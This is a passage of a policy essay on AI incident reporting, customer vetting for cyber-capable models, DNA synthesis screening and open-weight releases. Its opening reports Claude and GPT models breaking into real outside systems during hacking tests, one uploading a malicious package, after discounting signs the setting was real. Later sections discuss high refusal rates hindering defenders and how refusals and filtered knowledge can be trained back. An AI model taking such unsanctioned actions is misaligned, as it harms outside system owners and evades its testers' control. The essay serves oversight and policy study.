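Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a test of its hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic examined the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) and concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

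The UK AI Security Institute found a related problem in its tests of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had given the model's agents live internet access so they could download tools, and had named the simulated networks they could attack. According to OpenAI, the model took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulation. The institute found that its own instructions may have contributed, because it had not explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

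These disclosures are valuable because they show a similar weakness at three organisations. Each tested a model that was good at hacking and left it a route to the internet. Other developers can check their own tests for the same mistake now, without waiting to learn why the models behaved as they did.

The disclosures might have been more valuable if they had come earlier. OpenAI's agents used the wiki before the break-in at Hugging Face. As in United's 1974 incident, one company had a warning that others never received. No one can know whether publishing the warning would have prevented any of the July incidents, but it would have given other developers a reason to look.

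### Counts, definitions and investigators

Nineteen cases are a small selection. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes by late September. Many may turn out to be trivial, but outsiders cannot tell because the companies choose which cases to publish.

Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether agents were becoming safer, because the count also rises with use, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns. Suppose a company records 10 break-ins among 1 billion agent runs in the spring, and 20 among 4 billion in the autumn. The count has doubled, but the rate has halved, from 10 per billion runs to 5. People can calculate this rate for aviation because they know how many flights there are. AI companies could publish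 the number of agent runs, or at least the hours their agents worked, without revealing what any customer did.

Companies would also have to count incidents the same way. If 500 agents exploit the same flaw on the same afternoon, one company might record a single incident and another 500. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident, and OpenAI uses its own "critical" rating.

The third gap is independent investigation. When an agent misbehaves inside a company, the company usually gathers the evidence, decides the cause and writes the public account. The British tests were an exception, because an outside body ran them.

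In one respect, an AI investigator would have an easier job than one at the National Transportation Safety Board. An investigator who has the model and its original instructions can rerun a test a thousand times, whereas a crashed flight cannot be repeated. Suppose the model attacks an outside system in 50 of 1,000 runs, but in only five when the investigator adds a sentence forbidding this and repeats the test. The unclear instructions were apparently a large part of the cause, but not all of it.

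This works only if the company keeps the model, the logs and a copy of the test environment, and lets the investigator use them. The Commission can demand information and access to models from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so it could do some of this work. California's law lets the state's emergency office review reports but does not set up a team to investigate them. *Trust but Verify*, a November review of the law by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), says the state will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

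### Whether mandates discourage candour

The Frontier Model Forum warns that governments could receive less information if they demand too much. Lawyers may advise a company's staff not to mention early warning signs to other firms if the company must formally report every anomaly, or if joining a voluntary exchange creates new duties to report. The Forum also thinks short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they assume a company already knows the cause. It would limit mandatory reports to clearly defined harms and leave most near misses to voluntary channels.

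The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, and they would benefit from narrow duties. That interest is a reason for caution about the Forum's advice but doesn't make it wrong. The FAA's empty mailbox in 1975 is good evidence that people stay silent when they expect punishment. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

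The first argument for mandatory reporting is that companies leave incidents out when they can choose what to report. OpenAI was slow to disclose both the wiki episode and the Medicare breach. A voluntary system also puts the most open company at a disadvantage, because its incidents make headlines while a silent competitor appears to have none. Requiring every company to report reduces this disadvantage.

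Mandatory reporting can also change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. They also cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the main database of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical products, come from manufacturers that are legally required to file them. The 76 experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues also favoured incident reporting, on the assumption that it worked well.

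Much of the Forum's concern is about how reporting rules are designed, and governments can address it. The EU code asks for a quick first report and a fuller account later, so a company doesn't have to guess at the cause in the first report. The Commission also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

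Near misses are harder to write reporting rules for. The Forum would leave them to companies, but the break-ins of 2026 were mostly near misses, and some were the best available warning of worse to come. A sensible compromise would be to require companies to report any unauthorised entry by an agent into someone else's system, even if it does no damage, because such entries are fairly easy to identify. For vaguer warning signs, a separate body without the power to punish could accept confidential reports from companies and individual engineers. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, but it has no equivalent of the FAA's waiver of penalties for people who admit a mistake.

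### Slow harms and short-lived models

Reporting works much less well when no single event is serious enough to report. Suppose scammers use a chatbot to cheat 10,000 people out of $200 each. The total loss is $2 million, far below California's threshold of $1 billion, and each victim knows about only one small theft. Neither the victims nor the company would recognise the thefts as an incident.

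Pesticide incident reporting is a better model for such harms than aviation reporting. In the United States, farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state agencies all contribute information, because each sees only part of the problem. When banks, clinics and consumer agencies record a fraud or a mental-health crisis, they could similarly ask whether a chatbot was involved, though the answers would often be uncertain.

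The cause of an incident may also be in dispute. If a man talks to a chatbot for months and then harms himself, his family may blame the chatbot, while the company points to his illness or job loss. An investigator could rerun the conversation to see how else the model might have replied, but that would not show whether a different reply would have helped him. Studies that compare many users could reveal a pattern, but they would take longer and would not establish what caused this man to harm himself.

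Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one flight can protect passengers on thousands of later ones. But an AI company may replace a model before researchers understand its failure. If a company reported an AI incident in California in January 2026, the first public summary to include it would appear almost a year later.

How much this delay matters depends on the lesson. Learning that one model misreads a particular instruction may be useless for its successor, but learning that testers left a route to the internet open, or gave an agent a password it did not need, is useful for whichever model the company tests next. Developers need the second kind of lesson within days, even if the first report is only a paragraph long and the cause is still uncertain.

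## Customer checks, supplier screening and open-weight models

Banks and gene-synthesis firms try to stop dangerous customers by checking who is buying before they supply anything, whereas companies file incident reports after something has gone wrong. These checks rely on the gate condition, because they only work if people who intend harm have to pass a checkpoint to get what they need. An AI company can set up such a checkpoint for a model it runs itself, but not for one that anyone can download.

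### How a bank checks a customer

Banks call their customer checks "know your customer". When a woman opens an account for her import business at an American bank, the bank must collect her name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and confirm them against a document or a database. It compares her name with government sanctions lists. Because the account belongs to a company, the bank also asks who controls the company and who owns 25% or more of it. It asks what the business does so that it knows roughly what payments to expect. If the business expected to take in $20,000 a month and receives $2 million from abroad, the bank can see that the payment is unusual.

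The checks are useful even when they don't turn a criminal away, because they attach a real name to an account. That helps the police later and makes it harder for a banned customer to come back. OpenAI had no such check to help it block the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who opened a second ChatGPT account after it banned her first.

Customer checks are also expensive. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools, estimated that complying with financial-crime rules cost $206 billion worldwide in 2023, including monitoring and reporting as well as identity checks. The measurable effect on criminals' money is small. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. The researcher Ronald Pol argued in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy as a whole affects less than 0.1% of criminal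 finances and costs more than a hundred times what it recovers.

These estimates leave out criminals whom the checks deterred or pushed into slower and costlier methods, and nobody knows how many there are. So the figures don't prove the checks are useless, but they give a reason to doubt that identity checks will stop well-funded offenders, who can pay someone else to pass them.

Offenders can also look for a careless gatekeeper. A money launderer needs only one firm that will register a company without asking for proper identification. For *Global Shell Games*, published in 2014, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 company-registration firms in 182 countries. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any.

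The checks also shut out honest people. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Banks that fear fines may also drop a whole group of customers without assessing them individually. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including one that Somali families in Britain relied on to send money home.

### Verified access to hacking skills

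AI companies began to build similar access checks for cybersecurity because refusals were hindering defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI responded with Daybreak, a programme with two levels of approval, called Blue and Red.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports test results on how often the company's models respond to advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into a working attack or getting round a login.

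| Access | Intended work | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard account | Reviewing and patching code | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | Authorised break-in tests and research on how to exploit flaws | 95.0% |

The first two rows are for GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, and the third is for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for this work. Approval for Blue removes the filters around the general model but hardly changes how often it answers the most dangerous requests, because the model itself still refuses them. The approval check for Red therefore matters most for attackers. However, the test measures only how often a model answers, not how much the answers would help someone who already has ordinary hacking tools.

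OpenAI verifies users' identities and has them sign a statement about how they will use the model before approving them, then monitors what they do. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device used to log in, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to take over an account. The newest specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval, and OpenAI tells customers to check that their requests come from an internet address on an approved list.

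OpenAI can confirm an applicant's identity much more easily than it can confirm that she has permission to attack a particular server. Its rules allow customers to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but a consultant might have fifty clients, and contacting all of them would be impractical. To verify permission, OpenAI therefore has to rely largely on the signed statement and on monitoring.

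Requiring approval for access also makes monitoring easier. Suppose OpenAI approves 5,000 people, five of whom are attackers. The detector in the earlier illustration caught 99% of offenders and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. Among these 5,000 people, it would flag about five attackers and five innocent users, so half its flags would be correct, compared with one in a thousand among a billion users. A company can investigate ten people properly while the other 4,990 keep using the stronger model.

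Some developers restrict access more tightly. Anthropic limits its Mythos 5 model to a few companies in its Glasswing programme, which helps makers of critical infrastructure find and fix flaws, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would give only a handful of partners the full hacking abilities of its Astra model. The partners included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them.

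OpenAI also regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so it earns money when it judges an applicant trustworthy. Under its rules, a contract or purchase does not guarantee access. Outsiders can't check how closely it follows these rules, because it publishes neither the list of approved organisations nor the share of applicants it rejects.

Governments have also decided who can use a model. In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the Trump administration, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but said it should not become the long-term default.

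### Vetting scientists

Since 2025, OpenAI has run a comparable scheme for life scientists, giving vetted customers a less restricted version of GPT-5 for work such as biodefence. Anthropic concluded from its misuse investigations that the most advanced biological help should also be reserved for vetted customers.

Vetting customers is probably easier in biology than in cybersecurity. Work on dangerous viruses usually takes place in institutions that have safety committees, permits and locked laboratories, so a provider can ask the institution to vouch for the scientist. A talented security researcher may work alone, with no permit and no employer to vouch for her.

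But an institution's approval covers only the people it knows about. The platform behind the chikungunya application gave dozens of scientists covert access to Claude, and a reseller could do the same with an approved account. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling access or sharing it with outsiders. This rule gives OpenAI grounds to close an account, but OpenAI must first detect that the account is being shared.

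### Whom the checks exclude

The volunteer who maintains the image library can apply for Daybreak Blue as an individual. Blue would help her use some models to look for flaws, but OpenAI says its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users. If she wants to prove a flaw is dangerous by building a working attack, she probably needs Red, and she can't apply for it on her own.

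This was not so clear in August, when OpenAI announced both levels for approved individuals and organisations. OpenAI also withdrew some researchers' access that month. By the end of November, its rules limited Red to businesses and a few individuals with exceptional access. A company may have good reasons to narrow a programme once it sees how people use it. But a researcher who loses access during an investigation may be unable to finish testing a fix, and she can't plan around a tool that may disappear. A fair programme would explain why she lost access and let her appeal.

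Age is another barrier, since individual applicants must be at least 18 and many good security researchers start as teenagers. Nationality can also be a barrier. eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that the June preview of GPT-5.6 was limited to partners in the United States. A maintainer who works under a pseudonym, perhaps because she lives under a repressive government, might have to risk her safety by identifying herself to get access.

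Past work is an unreliable basis for admitting such people. In 2024, an engineer discovered a back door in xz Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had put it there after about two years of useful work, which had earned the original maintainer's trust. A scheme that admitted anyone with a good record in open-source software would have admitted this attacker. An identity check might have stopped the attacker, though a government agency could give its employee convincing false papers.

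OpenAI has tried to reach smaller organisations in other ways. It says approved security firms can use the restricted models in services they sell, so a school could benefit without passing the check itself. It says it has also committed $10 million in free use of its models through a grant programme, whose first recipients include the software-security firms Socket and Semgrep. These arrangements suit organisations that can hire a security firm or win a grant, but are less useful to a volunteer with no budget and little time.

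### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Gene-synthesis firms check both the order and the customer. If a laboratory orders a gene for part of a toxin, software compares the sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and passes any match to an expert. The firm also checks whether the laboratory exists, whether the buyer works there and whether the stated purpose makes sense. It will supply a vaccine institute with the right permits, but it will refuse a buyer who has no laboratory and wants the package sent to a flat, and may tell the authorities.

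A DNA synthesis firm has reason to check both sequences and customers. If it checked only sequences, it would have to turn away vaccine researchers or sell toxin genes to anybody, and if it checked only customers, it would have to trust every employee of every real institution. A chatbot provider could likewise check both requests and customers, but it would learn less from the requests. A DNA sequence reveals a good deal about what the finished molecule might do, whereas a question about laboratory technique may reveal almost nothing about the experiment.

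Synthesis is also a good point at which to screen orders. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls it a "key choke point" because it turns a digital design into physical material.

Firms in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009, agree to screen both orders and customers, and the group estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. In 2023, MIT researchers, with the FBI's approval, sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 pandemic flu virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The suppliers broke no law, and having a few pieces is a long way from making a live virus. Still, the test showed that a buyer could get past the checks at nearly all the firms tested, not just a few careless ones.

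### The Science study of redesigned proteins

Screening software checks for resemblance to known threats, so, like a hash list, it depends on threats recurring. AI design tools can weaken it by proposing a protein that may work like a known toxin but has a different sequence. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, Science, October 2025) tested how much this weakens screening.

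Researchers used AI to generate DNA codes for more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. They then ran the codes through screening software used by DNA manufacturers. The software flagged the variants inconsistently, and thousands went undetected. The researchers worked only on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

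Wittmann and colleagues then worked with the software's makers and four synthesis companies on an update. In a second trial, the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports.

The 3% miss rate is not an attacker's chance of success, because the sequences were computer predictions and a redesigned protein may not fold properly or do anything harmful. An attacker would also have to pass the customer check, then make and use the protein. However, the 97% detection rate applies to the design tools used in the study, and the updated software may catch a smaller share of the variants that newer tools produce. An expert who commented for the Science Media Centre said it is harder to predict which entirely new proteins could be dangerous. The software has no dangerous original to compare such a protein with.

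The repair went much better than jailbreak repairs usually do. A few software makers supply many synthesis firms, so one update could protect a large part of the industry, and the researchers arranged it before they published. The update makes no difference, though, at firms that don't screen their orders. The researchers also restricted access to their results. IBBIS, a biosecurity standards nonprofit, holds the sensitive data and reviews who wants it and why.

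### Whether suppliers have to screen

Governments have been slow to make DNA screening compulsory. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would require the suppliers themselves to screen.

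In October 2024, Britain published voluntary guidance that asks suppliers to check both sequences and customers. The European Commission proposed binding checks in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the draft before suppliers have to obey it.

When the law doesn't require screening, a DNA supplier that screens pays for software and experts, delays some orders and loses others. A rival that skips the checks can deliver faster and charge less. Banks had the same incentive until the law required them all to identify their customers. A national law would remove the advantage of skipping checks among domestic suppliers, but buyers could still order from a supplier in a country without one. Benchtop machines that make DNA leave another gap, because their owners don't have to order DNA from a supplier. The machine's seller would have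 to check the buyer or build screening into the machine.

### No account, no log, no recall

Users can download an open-weight model without opening an account, so the developer has no account to close. Their conversations stay on their own computers, where no trust-and-safety team can review them. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can publish a safer version but can't recall the old one. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) contrasts open-weight models with hosted services, whose operators can restrict access, monitor use and update safeguards.

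Some customer checks are still possible for the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than 40 times as much as a 32-gigabyte laptop has. Most people who want to use it therefore rent servers or pay a company that hosts the model, and either business could check its customers. A host can also monitor conversations, but a firm that only rents out servers usually can't see what its customers run on them. Cheaper models will also in time do what the largest ones do now.

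The effect of a gate depends on what people do after it stops them. Suppose that people make 100 attempts to get harmful help from AI. Services with a gate receive 90 of these attempts and stop 80% of them, or 72. The other ten attempts use models without a gate and succeed. Then half of the 72 people who were stopped move to an ungated model and get what they wanted, which leaves only 36 stopped. (All the numbers are invented.)

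| Situation | Stopped | Get help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 72 | 28 |
| Half of those stopped switch | 36 | 64 |
| Half switch, but the gate stops 95% | 43 | 57 |
| A quarter switch, and the gate stops 80% | 54 | 46 |

In this example, a much stricter gate would stop only seven more people, and it would probably refuse many more honest applicants. Halving the share who switch would stop 18 more. That share depends on how good the ungated models are, what it costs to run them and how determined the user is. A teenager who is merely curious may give up after a refusal, but a criminal gang with a technician probably won't.

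The table shows how many people get help but doesn't measure how many cause harm. A weaker open model might answer all of an attacker's questions and still leave them with malware that doesn't work. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how much worse the ungated model is at the particular task, and that gap has been shrinking.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has full control over the model only until it publishes them. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. During training, the company had noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed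 both before publishing the weights and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. Each model received a program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released one on 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3%, and a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 85.7%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

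The removals doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but they took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, which would otherwise have been 57.2 percentage points. The rest of the hacking skill apparently came with general programming skill. That is plausible, because someone who can work out why a program crashes already knows much of what is needed to make it crash on purpose. A developer that wanted to remove much more of the hacking skill might have to accept a model that is worse at programming.

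Removing knowledge from an open model is still a better safeguard than training it to refuse. When the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with requests to develop attacks, according to The Decoder. Even when a developer trains an open model to refuse, users can train the refusals away. Missing knowledge takes more work to restore, although a capable group could retrain the model on security material, much of which is public.

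Filtering may work better in biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study, researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups filtered material related to biological threats out of a model's training data. The model kept its general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. A likely reason is that specialised facts about pathogens make up a small, separate part of what a model learns, whereas writing a cyberattack draws on the same skills as fixing a bug. However, the study also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt.

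Moonshot does not want to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It considers K3.1 Pro acceptable because closed models that had been public for at least three months were still better at hacking. But the closed models have gates and filters, so attackers may get far less help from them than their best scores suggest. The DeepSeek model is a fairer comparison because attackers could already download it, and that comparison suggests K3.1 Pro added little to what they had. Moonshot's rule would also permit more dangerous releases every time a closed model improved.

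A government could set an absolute limit instead. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban technology for generating malware with AI and restrict AI tools that find vulnerabilities. If China counted publishing weights as an export, a Chinese developer might have to satisfy the authorities before releasing a model. The government could then block a release, but it may want the same tools for its own hackers.

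### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights argue first that open models help defenders whom customer checks exclude. Moonshot argues that these models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely receive a security review. The maintainer of the image library can run an open model without proving her identity or finding an employer to apply for her. A hospital can run one on its own computers and avoid sending details of its security weaknesses to an American company.

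A downloaded model also can't be switched off by someone else. Customers of Fable 5 lost it overnight in June because of a dispute between its developer and the US government, and foreign customers have to consider that this could happen again. For a national health service or a power company, that risk may be a stronger reason than price to choose an open model.

Restrictions on one model also achieve less when similar models are freely available, because they may mostly slow down the people who comply. Former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks that weren't also present with other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

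Some supporters of open models distrust the motives of the companies that warn about them, but neither side's motives are evidence of how dangerous a model is. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, argues in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the heads of American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they saw a serious competitive threat. They do have that motive, and Moonshot sells its open models at well below their prices. Moonshot also has commercial reasons for its position, since it can keep selling subscriptions and hosted access after others have copied the weights, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains.

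Users of an open-weight model can inspect and modify it but may learn little about its training data, so a hospital using one can't be sure what the developer trained it to do. Outside researchers can still test the model for hidden behaviour more thoroughly than they could through a company's chat window.

These arguments are strongest for ordinary hacking skills, because millions of people have software to defend, they can use the same skills as attackers, and a patch fixes a flaw permanently. The arguments are much weaker for detailed help with dangerous pathogens. Few legitimate users need that help, those who do can usually pass a check, and protecting people against a pathogen takes longer than a week. So it would be reasonable to publish a model that is good at finding bugs while filtering out the most dangerous biology, and to require DNA suppliers to screen every order in case the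 filter fails.

Before releasing the weights, the developer should pay a skilled team to try to restore the dangerous knowledge removed from the model. If the team succeeds in a weekend for a few thousand dollars, a buyer turned away by every gated service could too.
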